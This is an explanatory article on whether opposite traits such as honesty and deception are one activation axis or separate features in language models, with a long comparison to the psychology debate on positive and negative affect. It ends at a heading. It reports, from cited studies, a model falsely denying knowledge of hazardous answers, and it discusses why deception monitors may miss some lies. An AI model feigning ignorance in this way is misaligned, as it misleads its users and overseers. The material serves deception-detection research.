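# Are opposite behavioral traits one axis or separate features inside language models?

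## What does it mean for two traits to be opposites or independent inside a model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, which can be honest or deceptive, flattering or blunt, compliant or obstructive. English treats many such behavioral traits as pairs of opposites, and researchers who look for the traits inside the network often assume the same pairing. They look for a single line through the model's internal activity with, for example, deception at one end and honesty at the other. Deception and honesty could instead be two separate features, in which case a text could show both or neither, and one could change without the other.

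Two common safety techniques depend on whether opposite traits lie on one axis. Suppressing a model's internal signal for deception makes it more honest only if deception and honesty are opposite ends of the same axis. Otherwise, its output may become less deceptive without becoming more honest. Likewise, finding no deception signal while monitoring a model is evidence of honesty only if a low value for deception means a high value for honesty.

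### Activations, directions and the tools that use them

Suppose a car dealer's chatbot has a prompt that includes an inspection report listing a failing gearbox in one car. A buyer asks, "Is anything wrong with this car?" An honest reply is "Yes, the gearbox is failing." A deceptive reply is "No, it is in perfect condition." A neutral reply might be "It is a blue estate with five doors." The attribute here is honesty, and its poles are its two contrasting values, honest and deceptive. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from an earlier benchmark, under which the deceptive reply is a lie because it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. The neutral reply is harder to classify because a strict reader would call it evasive, so choosing neutral examples requires a judgment about where deception begins.

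While the model processes a reply, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The activation is the sum of the token's input embedding and the outputs of all the network's blocks up to that layer. In the models examined in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), it has several thousand entries, so it is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction is a line of travel in that space.

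Most research on traits starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's representation space (Park, Choe and Veitch, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which counts against the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that a failed feature was not one of those represented as directions. Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset for each claim.

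Whether a test finds a linear feature can depend on which categories the researcher chooses. Lee and colleagues describe a test on a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers reading the network's activations could tell white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but they reached 99% when telling "my" stones from "your" stones. A researcher who had tried only white and black might have concluded that the network did not encode the board linearly. "Honest" and "deceptive" are also categories chosen by people, and they may not match the ones the network uses.

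The simplest way to obtain a direction is to average a model's activations over many deceptive replies, do the same for many honest ones, and subtract the honest average from the deceptive one. The result is called a mean-difference vector. Al Zami and colleagues used one to build a lie detector. They had models play deceptive and honest roles, computed the vector from the activations, and scored new replies by how far they lay along it.

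Researchers compare two vectors using cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues point out that in a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to a right angle. A cosine near 0 is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model represents two traits separately.

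A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from an activation. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a score such as "how deceptive". Steering changes the activation by replacing *h* with *h* + β*v*, where *v* is a direction and β sets the strength, and the model continues from there. The best direction for probing a concept may differ from the best direction for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models at ten depths each. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the plain mean difference than those that worked best for probing.

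A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that finds directions without labeled examples. It learns to reconstruct each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training objective, which *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) sets out, penalizes both reconstruction error and the sum of the weights, so most weights are zero on any given token. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and in most designs its weight cannot be negative. A latent may correspond to a feature of the model, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that showing that it does takes further evidence.

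### Four hypotheses

Two dimensions are enough to show the main possibilities. The origin is the average activation of neutral replies, and the other replies are plotted by their shift from it. The last column is for a reply that shows both traits, such as "The gearbox is failing, but the brakes are new" when the inspection found the brakes worn. The coordinates are invented, on the assumption that the shifts from the two traits add up.

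| Hypothesis | Honest | Deceptive | Cosine | Neutral | Both traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signed axis | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Two unrelated directions | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Partly opposed directions with a shared component | (1, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Several features on each side | (1, 0) or (0.6, −0.8) | (−1, 0) or (0, 1) | −0.95 between the pole averages | (0, 0) | depends on the features |

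On one signed axis, deception is a negative amount of honesty. Averaged over the whole reply, the mixed reply gets the same neutral score as the remark about the blue estate, because its true and false halves cancel. A monitor that scores one token at a time could still detect the swing from one side to the other.

With two unrelated directions, the mixed reply lies far from neutral text, and we can identify it by reading both coordinates. Steering also works differently than it does with a single axis. If an engineer removes the deceptive shift from a reply at (0, 1), the reply moves to (0, 0), which is neutral, and making it honest would require a separate shift along the honesty direction.

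The hypothesis of partly opposed directions combines the two pictures. The horizontal coordinate separates honest from deceptive replies, while the vertical coordinate, the shared component, rises for both. In the example, the shared component might reflect that both replies make a claim about the car's condition, which the remark about its color does not. A larger shared component raises the cosine. If the honest reply is at (1, 2) and the deceptive one is at (−1, 2), the cosine is +0.6, even though their horizontal coordinates are exact opposites.

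When the averages are at (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the cosine between them is 0, and the drawing is the same as for two unrelated directions, rotated by 45 degrees. The positions of the averages therefore can't show which of the two hypotheses is right. A researcher has to test whether the vertical coordinate also rises for claims in which nobody's honesty is at stake, and whether changing that coordinate alone changes the model's behavior.

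In the last row, replies can be honest or deceptive in different ways. An honest reply may state the fault, at (1, 0), or admit a gap, as in "The inspection did not cover the tires", at (0.6, −0.8). A deceptive reply may invent a clean record, at (−1, 0), or feign ignorance, as in "I have no information about the gearbox", at (0, 1). The averages of the two poles are nearly opposite, yet stating the fault and feigning ignorance are at a right angle, and a probe for invented records gives feigned ignorance a score of zero. Neutral text is still at the origin because none of the features is active. The position of a mixed reply depends on what it combines. A true statement and an invention cancel out to the origin, while a true statement and feigned ignorance add up to (1, 1).

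Al Zami and colleagues found a similar case in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one of their test sets, the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although other tests show that it can answer them. They first tried a direction built from role-played deceivers who all lie by controlling what they disclose, but at one layer it ranked honest answers above the lies, with an AUROC of 0.148. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing.) They then built a "knowledge direction" from questions that the model can answer and questions that nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The results suggest that "deceptive" can cover more than one internal signal, though the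 failure on one model is a reason not to assume that this split is universal.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment similar to the car example with its three replies. Models judged factual statements under three instructions: be truthful, be deceptive and answer incorrectly, or just judge the statement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right on about 97% of simple affirmative statements under the truthful and neutral instructions, and on 10% under the deceptive one. Its internal representations were similar under the truthful and neutral instructions but shifted under the deceptive one, most sharply around layers 10 to 15. If the two traits were opposite ends of one axis with neutral text in the middle, truthful replies should have moved about as far from neutral as deceptive ones, in the opposite direction. The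 result does not refute that hypothesis, however, because the model also answered truthfully under the neutral instruction. The comparison therefore shows where the model's default behavior falls, but not where a reply with neither trait would fall.

### Two ways to build the contrast

The hypotheses concern shifts away from neutral text, but researchers often build their vectors without any neutral text. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) draws the underlying distinction between binary features and binary contrasts. A binary feature records whether an attribute is present, such as animal or not animal, while a binary contrast is between two specific values, such as mammal and bird.

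Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, apply the distinction to the poles of an attribute. Comparing "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" is a bipolar contrast. Comparing it with "This film lasts two hours" is a presence-absence contrast, which they call unipolar. If μ₊, μ₋ and μ₀ are the average activations for the target pole, the opposite pole and neutral text, the two vectors are

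- bipolar: μ₊ − μ₋
- presence-absence: μ₊ − μ₀

A bipolar contrast cannot distinguish between the first three rows of the table. Subtracting deceptive from honest gives (2, 0) for one signed axis, (1, −1) for two unrelated directions and (2, 0) for two partly opposed directions. In all three cases, the result is a single line with honest replies at one end, deceptive replies at the other, and both the neutral and mixed replies at zero. Reversing the subtraction only flips the sign, so a "deception vector" and an "honesty vector" from the same bipolar contrast always have a cosine of −1, however the model represents the two traits.

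If each pole's direction is found by contrasting text that shows the trait with text that doesn't, the two directions can be at any angle to each other. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) instead isolates what the poles have in common, by averaging their activations and subtracting those for neutral text. In the table, this method gives (0, 0) for one signed axis, (0.5, 0.5) for unrelated directions and (0, 0.5) for partly opposed ones.

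The choice of contrast also matters in real models. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested both contrasts for sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression, adding vectors of equal length to activations in five models. They measured the effect with a classifier that separates the poles. On average, the bipolar vector raised the evidence for the target pole by 0.29 standardized units and lowered the evidence for the opposite pole by the same amount. The presence-absence vector shifted the evidence by 0.055. Most of the presence-absence vector evidently did not point from one pole to the other, which fits a sizable shared component. This result could also reflect differences in topic or wording between neutral and opinionated sentences, and the measurement was made on edited activations rather than on generated text.

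### Three senses of "opposite"

Logicians distinguish two kinds of opposition in meaning. The chapter *Negation and Opposition* explains that contradictories always differ in truth value, whereas contraries can both be false but cannot both be true. "Honest" and "not honest" are contradictories. "Flattering" and "insulting" are contraries, since "The train leaves at nine" is neither. For a single claim, "honest" and "deceptive" behave like contraries, though people can treat them as contradictories in everyday talk. The remark about the blue estate, for example, is neither a disclosure nor a lie. A reply with several claims can contain both honest and deceptive ones. So a reply that is not deceptive is not necessarily honest.

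Two traits are geometrically opposite when their activation shifts from neutral text have a cosine near −1. Opposite meanings do not guarantee this. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two words are synonyms or antonyms. In the Pythia models, there was a modest difference at the input layer that disappeared in later layers, although probes could still recover the relation. Findings on personality traits differ. *PERSONA* (2026) reports strongly negative cosines between the vectors of opposing traits. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on examples of one trait, and measured how this shifted activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, between 0.09 and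 0.84.

Much of that agreement came from a drift shared by all the fine-tuned copies, which made up about half the length of each shift. After Hunter and colleagues removed this drift, trait pairs that looked opposite in behavior were still no more geometrically opposed than random pairs. This does not flatly contradict *PERSONA*, because the shift that training on a trait causes on neutral prompts may differ from the activation produced by text that displays the trait.

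In the causal sense, two traits are opposites if pushing the model toward one pushes it away from the other. Some studies assume this. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) obtains a vector for low conscientiousness by reversing the sign of the one for high conscientiousness. Two features are causally independent if changing one leaves the model's use of the other unchanged, and a right angle between their vectors does not establish this. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one refusal direction changed how strongly another, at a right angle to it, showed up in the network's activations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution too. It proves that the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it out can be almost at right angles, and that two different features can have nearly the same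 representation vector. Neither happens if all these vectors have lengths close to 1.

A causal test therefore has to intervene on the model. Park and colleagues propose that a direction represents a concept if adding it makes that concept more likely without affecting any other concept that can vary independently, as a sentence's language can vary independently of its subject's sex. A test of honesty and deception has to change each trait and measure the effect on the other, because the two effects can differ in size. In a later set of fine-tuning runs by Hunter and colleagues, training toward honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standardized units, while training toward narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08.

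## What did psychologists conclude about whether good and bad feelings are opposites?

Psychologists have debated a similar question about moods for decades. From the 1950s onward, researchers who asked people to rate their good and bad feelings often found that the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, even though happiness and sadness seem to be opposites. By 1999, leading figures on both sides agreed that pleasant and unpleasant feelings form a single axis in self-reports. Psychologists still disagree about whether people can feel happy and sad at the same moment, and about whether one system or two produces these feelings.

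Much of the evidence consists of correlations between people's ratings of their own feelings. A correlation is −1 if one rating falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 if the two have no straight-line relation.

### The two-factor view and its questionnaire

In 1985, the psychologists David Watson and Auke Tellegen proposed that two dimensions capture the basic structure of self-rated mood. One way to draw them is with an axis from unpleasant to pleasant and another from low to high arousal. Rotating these axes by 45 degrees gives the pair that Watson and Tellegen emphasized, Positive Affect and Negative Affect ("affect" means feelings and moods). Positive Affect runs from sadness and lethargy to enthusiasm and alertness, and Negative Affect runs from calm to distress, such as fear, anger or guilt.

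Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988), in *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*, turned these axes into a questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS). They started with 60 mood words and kept those with a strong statistical link to one dimension (at least 0.40) and a weak link to the other (below 0.25). The final list does not include "happy" or "sad". Its ten positive words include "excited", "proud" and "alert", and its ten negative words include "scared", "hostile" and "jittery".

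People rated each word from 1 to 5 for periods ranging from "right now" to "in general". In six samples of 586 to 1,002 people, mostly students, the correlation between the two scales was between −0.12 and −0.23, so the scales shared at most about 5% of their variance. This low correlation was partly a product of the design, because Watson and colleagues had chosen words for each scale that were only weakly related to the other dimension. Earlier studies had linked Negative Affect to stress and health complaints, and Positive Affect to social activity. Many psychologists took such results as evidence that good and bad feelings are independent.

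### Correcting for error

In 1993, Donald Green, Susan Goldman and Peter Salovey challenged the claim of independence in "Measurement Error Masks Bipolarity in Affect Ratings". They pointed to two kinds of error. The first is random error, such as a careless tick, which moves any correlation toward 0. The second comes from response habits. Some people choose high numbers for every word, which raises their happiness and sadness ratings together and pushes the correlation upward.

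An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose happiness and sadness are exact opposites, *T* and −*T*, and the ratings are

- happiness rating = *T* + *H* + *e*₁
- sadness rating = −*T* + *H* + *e*₂

where *H* is the person's habit of choosing high numbers and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are random errors. Let *T* have a variance of 1 and let the other three have a variance of 0.5 each, all independent of one another. The covariance of the two ratings is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and each rating has a variance of 2, so the correlation is −0.25. With the random errors but no response habit, it would be −0.67.

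Green and his coauthors asked about each feeling in several answer formats. A habit tied to one format distorts only the answers in that format, whereas a real relation between the feelings should appear in all of them. Comparing the formats let them correct for these distortions and estimate the correlation between the feelings themselves. *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect* (Feldman Barrett and Russell, 1998) reports that, in one case, the correlation between happiness and sadness was −0.25 before correction and −0.84 after it.

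Such corrections made less difference to the PANAS scales. Feldman Barrett and Russell list three analyses, which put the corrected correlation at −0.43, −0.44 and −0.58. Random error probably accounts for little of the change, because the items within each scale correlate well with one another. With the reliabilities that Watson and colleagues report, a standard correction for random error alone moves their "right now" correlation only from −0.15 to −0.17. Even after the fuller corrections, the scales were far from exact opposites, so error was not the only reason the correlation fell short of −1.

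Even after correction, good and bad feelings do not always turn out to be opposites. Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson (1999), in *The Affect System Has Parallel and Integrative Processing Components*, describe a study of students' feelings toward two social groups. After correction, a single axis was enough to describe the students' feelings toward African Americans, but non-poor students' positive and negative feelings toward the poor remained substantially independent. Attitudes toward a group are not the same as moods, but the results suggest that whether good and bad feelings are opposites can depend on what people are reacting to.

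### Words that mix two dimensions

Feldman Barrett and Russell had an explanation for what error correction left over. The PANAS words differ in pleasantness, but words on both scales also describe an energized state. Let *x* be pleasantness and *y* be activation, the psychologists' term for how energized a person feels (it has nothing to do with the activations of a neural network). Assume that *x* and *y* are independent and each have a variance of 1. If the positive scale measures *x* + *y* and the negative scale measures −*x* + *y*, their covariance is

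−Var(*x*) + Var(*y*) = −1 + 1 = 0.

The two scales are therefore uncorrelated, even though unpleasantness, −*x*, is the exact opposite of pleasantness. The honest and deceptive replies in the previous section, at (1, 1) and (−1, 1), had a cosine of 0 because they also shared a component. Here the shared component is activation.

The scales need not mix pleasantness and activation equally. If one scale measures *ax* + *by* and the other measures −*ax* + *by*, where *x* is pleasantness and *y* is activation, their correlation is (*b*² − *a*²)/(*b*² + *a*²). This equals −0.43, the smallest of the corrected PANAS values, when *b* is about 0.63 times *a*. We would therefore expect that value from scales that measure mainly pleasantness but also a good deal of activation.

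The mixture can also make one feeling seem to change without the other. In a 1991 experiment, people who imagined winning the lottery scored higher on positive activated feelings, but their scores on negative activated feelings did not change. This could happen without separate systems for good and bad feelings. If imagining a win raises both pleasantness (*x*) and activation (*y*) by 1, the positive score (*x* + *y*) rises by 2 and the negative score (−*x* + *y*) stays the same.

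A fair test therefore has to compare true opposites. "Elated" is the opposite of "depressed", but not of "jittery", which is unpleasant but also energized, like "elated". Feldman Barrett and Russell chose pleasant and unpleasant words that covered the full range of activation. In a preliminary study of 129 people, they estimated a correlation of −0.92 between the two sets after correcting for measurement error.

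In *Issues in the dimensional structure of affect* (1999), Watson and Tellegen accepted that pleasant and unpleasant feelings form a bipolar dimension, and renamed their own two dimensions "positive activation" and "negative activation". *On the Dimensional and Hierarchical Structure of Affect*, which they wrote with Clark, likewise found that happiness and sadness form a largely bipolar structure, while the two activated dimensions are relatively independent. Their opponents, Russell and Carroll, concluded in *The Phoenix of Bipolarity* (1999) that the dispute had been mostly about words. But they acknowledged that the brain's mechanisms might follow Watson and Tellegen's axes rather than pleasantness and activation. Self-ratings alone cannot settle this question, because either pair of axes can describe the same ratings.

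### Why exact opposites can correlate at −0.467

Russell and Carroll's other objection concerned the way questionnaires record answers. Suppose that happiness and sadness are a single variable *z*, with positive values for happy, negative values for sad and 0 for neutral. Across people, *z* follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A happiness scale that runs from "not at all" to "extremely" can't record how sad someone is, so it gives every sad person a 0. The two scales then record

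- happiness: *P* = max(*z*, 0)
- sadness: *N* = max(−*z*, 0)

Someone with *z* = 1.2 gets 1.2 for happiness and 0 for sadness. The correlation follows in five steps:

1. One of the two scores is always 0, so the product *PN* is 0 for everyone, and its average is 0.
2. The average of each score is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This is the contribution from one half of the normal curve, with the other half counted as zeros.
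3. The covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages: 0 − 1/(2π), or about −0.159.
4. The average of *z*² is 1, and each half of the curve contributes half of it. Each score therefore has an average square of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341.
5. The correlation is the covariance divided by this variance: −0.159/0.341 = −1/(π − 1), or about −0.467.

If both scales recorded all of *z*, with opposite signs, a scatter plot of the scores would be a falling diagonal line. With the cut-off scores, the plot is an L, with happy people along one axis, sad people along the other, and neutral people at the corner. A correlation measures how well a straight line fits the scores, and no straight line fits an L well.

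The value −0.467 holds only under the stated conditions, including a neutral average and scales free of error. If the average person were one standard deviation to the happy side, the same calculation would give about −0.40. Yik (2007) concludes in *Culture gender and the bipolarity of momentary affect* that observed correlations between −0.47 and −1 are highly consistent with bipolarity. But such a correlation does not prove bipolarity, because two separate feelings that tend to suppress each other could also produce it. The L-shaped pattern is a stricter test because it requires that nobody report both feelings.

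Many questionnaires can't provide that test because respondents interpret the scales in different ways. *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* (Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo, 2001) describes how Carroll and Russell gave people a seven-point scale from "not happy" to "happy" and asked them to label the points in between. All of them put a negative word such as "sad" on the lowest unlabeled point. On such a scale, a mildly sad person may choose 2 for happiness and appear to feel somewhat happy as well as sad. Carroll and Russell therefore devised a stricter format. They first asked "Do you feel happy?" and asked how happy only if the answer was yes. With this format, 11% of people said they felt both happy and sad.

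Russell and Carroll (1999) argue in *On the bipolarity of positive and negative affect* that the correlation a bipolar model predicts also depends on the period people rate. Someone whose mood swings between joy and misery would have high averages for both happiness and sadness, while someone who always feels close to neutral would have low averages for both. Across many such people, the two averages would be positively correlated, even if nobody ever felt both at once.

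### The case for two systems

Some psychologists accept that reports of feelings are usually bipolar but deny that a single system produces them. John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson proposed the best-known account of this kind, the evaluative space model, in 1994. In this model, one system responds to what is attractive in a situation and another to what is threatening. Each system's activity can rise, fall or stay the same, which makes nine combinations. A later stage combines their responses into a tendency to approach or withdraw.

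Cacioppo and colleagues compare the systems behind good and bad feelings to two muscles in the arm. The biceps bends the arm and the triceps straightens it, so the forearm's position varies along one axis. But the brain controls the muscles separately and can tense both to stiffen the arm. Their effects are opposite because they act on the same joint. Similarly, an animal can't approach and flee at once, whatever is happening in its brain. Indifference, when both systems are quiet, and ambivalence, when both are strongly active, can therefore lead to the same middling behavior.

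Some of the support for treating good and bad feelings as separate comes from animal experiments. Sugar prompts rats to make the mouth movements of eating, and bitter quinine prompts movements of rejection. Rats that tasted a mixture alternated vigorously between the two reactions, which did not cancel out. In other studies, morphine raised the level of unpleasant brain stimulation at which animals tried to escape, but did not change how much they stimulated the reward areas of their own brains. This is evidence that reward and avoidance are causally independent, but the happiness and sadness that people report need not have the same structure.

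The model also predicts that the two systems respond differently to the strength of a stimulus. When there is very little input, the positive response is slightly stronger, which Cacioppo and colleagues call the positivity offset. As the input grows, the negative response rises faster, which they call the negativity bias. Over a limited range, we can write the two responses as straight lines, where *s* is the strength of the input:

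- positive response = *p*₀ + *p*₁*s*
- negative response = *n*₀ + *n*₁*s*

The positivity offset means that *p*₀ is greater than *n*₀, and the negativity bias means that *n*₁ is greater than *p*₁. Ratings of 472 pictures fitted both predictions. These ratings are weaker evidence for two systems than the drug experiments are, because a single axis with a steeper scale on its negative side and a slightly positive resting point could produce the same ratings. Most of the pictures that raised one kind of feeling also lowered the other.

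### Feeling happy and sad at once

Larsen and colleagues looked for mixed feelings in situations that seemed likely to produce them. They surveyed people entering or leaving a showing of *Life Is Beautiful*, a film in which a father uses comedy to hide the reality of a concentration camp from his son. They also surveyed students who were moving out of their dormitories or had just graduated, and compared them with other students on typical days. All three studies used Carroll and Russell's strict format. The table shows the share of people who said yes to both feelings in a pair.

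| Comparison | Happy and sad | Calm and tense | Relaxed and stressed | Excited and depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the film → after it | 10% → 44% | 9% → 12% | 19% → 9% | 4% → 7% |
| Typical day → moving out | 16% → 54% | 22% → 17% | 38% → 20% | 13% → 18% |
| Typical day → graduation | 20% → 50% | 33% → 21% | 33% → 23% | 8% → 14% |

Reports of being both happy and sad rose sharply on all three occasions. None of the other pairs rose significantly, as they should have if people had become more willing to say yes or had answered more carelessly. The same questions produced few mixed answers on typical days, which is evidence against another explanation Larsen and colleagues considered, that the questions themselves had prompted people to think of something happy and then something sad.

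The results also show why a correlation is a poor test of whether two feelings are opposites. After the film, happiness and sadness correlated at −0.43, close to the −0.467 that exact opposites can produce, yet 44% of the audience reported both, which put them in the space that the L leaves empty. On the other two occasions, the correlations were −0.02 and −0.16.

The evidence has limits. About half the people on these occasions did not report mixed feelings. On a typical day in November, 38% of students said they were both relaxed and stressed, so either the strict format still allows a lot of error or some mixed states are common without any special occasion.

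Russell's main reply was that people who report feeling good and bad at once may not be feeling both. According to Moore and Martin (2022) in *Taking Stock and Moving Forward*, he argued that such reports may reflect judgments about a situation. A graduate can judge that leaving college is sad in one respect and happy in another while having only one overall feeling. Another possibility is that people alternate quickly between the two feelings. Hoemann et al. (2017) propose that people perceive mixed emotions when their attention shifts between distinct but linked emotional events. A questionnaire that takes a minute to fill in can't distinguish quick alternation from two simultaneous feelings.

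### The debate in the 2020s

Psychologists have not settled whether good and bad feelings are opposites. Moore and Martin count 131 publications that mention mixed emotions in 2020, up from 12 in 2006, but conclude that resolving the debate will require evidence beyond self-reports. Replication Index's *The Relationship between Positive Affect and Negative Affect* (2023) also calls the topic unresolved and stresses that the correlation between the two varies with several factors. Psychologists agree more that people report mixed feelings. *Mixed emotions evoked when incongruent outward appearance and motion are combined* cites a meta-analysis that found such reports across different ways of prompting and measuring emotions.

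Researchers have also changed their methods. *Full throttle* points out that most tools for rating two dimensions continuously are built for bipolar ones and place neutral in the center, which leaves no place for a mixed state. *Ratings of valence, arousal, happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust, and surprise*, a set of norms for 24,000 Dutch words, similarly notes that people would typically rate a bittersweet concept as close to neutral on a bipolar scale. With separate scales, researchers can measure mixed feelings simply, as *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments* does by taking the smaller of a person's positive and negative ratings at each moment. A person who reports 4 and 3 scores 3, and one who reports 7 and 0 scores 0, although both pairs add up to 7.

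### Lessons for language models

Several of these problems can also arise inside a model. As with the PANAS scales, a shared component can hide an opposition, so researchers need poles that differ only in the trait. Cut-off scores are a risk with sparse autoencoders because their latents usually can't be negative. If two latents split one signed axis, they would correlate at −0.467 under the conditions of the derivation above. Plotting their values together would be more informative than the correlation. Averages over a long reply have the same weakness as ratings of a whole week.

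Like the arm, the output of a model that must answer yes or no can move along only one axis, even if separate features inside the model push toward each answer.

Other difficulties do not apply to language models, because researchers record activations directly. No one has to remember a mood, interpret a rating scale or resist the habit of choosing high numbers. Running the same text through the same model also gives nearly the same activations each time, so the recording has little random error. The choice of examples and the labels people give them can still introduce errors. Recording activations directly also does not resolve an objection like Russell's. An activation that rises when a model writes a lie might reflect the act of deceiving, or only that the text concerns deception.

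However, researchers can test such explanations in a language model by changing one feature and measuring the other, which psychologists can seldom do with human feelings. Experiments on models are needed to learn whether their emotion vectors form opposite pairs, because researchers can't predict this from the findings about people. Cacioppo and colleagues argue that evolution favored separate systems for attraction and threat because they make an animal's behavior more flexible, and a language model has no such evolutionary history.

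## How can the way of measuring create or hide an opposition?

Recording activations avoids many of the errors in mood questionnaires, but the researcher still has to turn the recordings into vectors and compare them. Some ways of doing this guarantee a negative cosine, whatever the model represents. Others push the cosine to zero or above, even when the model has a single signed axis. The same cosine can therefore support different hypotheses, depending on how the researcher obtained it.

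### Subtractions that guarantee an opposition

Two vectors from the same bipolar contrast always have a cosine of −1, even if the two classes of text are recipes and train timetables. Centering, which means subtracting the overall average from each class average, has the same effect but is easier to miss. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the two class averages, their midpoint is (μ₁ + μ₂)/2, and the centered vectors are (μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and (μ₂ − μ₁)/2, which are exact opposites.

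With more than two classes, centering still pushes the cosines down. Suppose there are *K* classes, with centered averages *c*₁ to *c*_K. The centered averages must add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too:

0 = |*c*₁ + … + *c*_K|² = (sum of all |*c*ᵢ|²) + (sum of all *c*ᵢ · *c*ⱼ with *i* ≠ *j*)

If every centered vector has length *r*, the first sum is *Kr*². The second sum has *K*(*K* − 1) terms, each equal to *r*² times a cosine. The average cosine must therefore be −1/(*K* − 1), which is −1 for two classes, −0.5 for three, −0.25 for five and about −0.04 for 24.

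*Neural Collapse Terminus* (2023) points out that −1/(*K* − 1) is also the lowest cosine that *K* vectors can have if every pair is at the same angle. According to *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), the centered class averages inside some classifiers approach this arrangement as training continues. Every pair of class averages then has the same negative cosine, but with more than two classes, no two averages point in opposite directions.

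When five emotions are centered, a cosine of −0.25 between joy and sadness is only the default value, so it is useful to compare it with the cosines of the other pairs in the same set. Hunter and colleagues similarly compared opposite trait pairs with random pairs after removing the drift that their fine-tuned models shared.

### How a shared component hides an opposition

Measuring each pole from neutral text avoids the built-in −1, but the result then depends on what the poles have in common. Let the shift from neutral be *m* + *s* for one pole and *m* − *s* for the other, where *m* is the shared component and *s* is at a right angle to it. The dot product of the two shifts is

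(*m* + *s*) · (*m* − *s*) = |*m*|² − |*s*|²

Because *m* and *s* are at a right angle, both shifts have the squared length |*m*|² + |*s*|². Dividing gives

cosine = (|*m*|² − |*s*|²) / (|*m*|² + |*s*|²)

| Length of *m* | Length of *s* | Cosine | Angle between the poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6 | 127° |
| 1 | 1 | (1 − 1)/2 = 0 | 90° |
| 2 | 1 | (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 | 53° |

All three rows contain a signed axis, with one pole at +*s*, the other at −*s* and neutral text at zero. The rows differ only in the amount of shared activity. Shared activity can therefore put two exactly opposed poles at a right angle and hide their opposition, as shared arousal did in the PANAS scales.

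The formula also works backward. If the cosine is *c*, the ratio |*m*|/|*s*| is √((1 + *c*)/(1 − *c*)).

But the formula can't establish that a signed axis exists, because it fits any two vectors of equal length. If *a* and *b* are two such vectors, then *m* = (*a* + *b*)/2 and *s* = (*a* − *b*)/2 are always at a right angle. Subtracting *m* from *a* and *b* leaves *s* and −*s*, which have a cosine of −1 even if the two poles are unrelated, such as recipes and timetables. Evidence that *m* is a real shared component has to come from texts not used to estimate it or from interventions.

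In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) found that the sign of the cosine between angry and happy depended on their shared component in Moshi, a speech model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli used 800 recordings per emotion from ten speakers and computed each emotion's vector as its average activation minus the average for neutral recordings. At layer 24, angry and happy had a cosine of +0.69. By the formula above, their shared part was about 2.3 times as long as the part that separated them. After Kuli estimated the direction that all four emotion vectors had most in common and removed it from each one, the cosine between angry and happy fell to −0.56.

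Neither number shows whether anger and happiness are opposites in Moshi. Three of the emotions (angry, happy and surprise) lay close to the shared direction, while sad did not, so removing that direction was much like centering three classes, which gives an average cosine of −0.5 whatever the classes are. A linear probe at the same layer could tell angry from happy recordings with 75% accuracy for speakers it had not been trained on, so the +0.69 does not mean that the model confuses the two emotions.

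Kuli's steering results suggest that the shared direction was also part of what made speech sound angry. An emotion classifier gave speech steered with the full angry vector an average anger score of 0.18. Removing half of the shared direction raised the anger score to 0.29 and halved the score for happiness, the emotion most often confused with anger. Removing all of it lowered the anger score to 0.02. A researcher who subtracts a shared component to get a "pure" trait vector may also remove part of the trait.

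### Noise and reused neutral text

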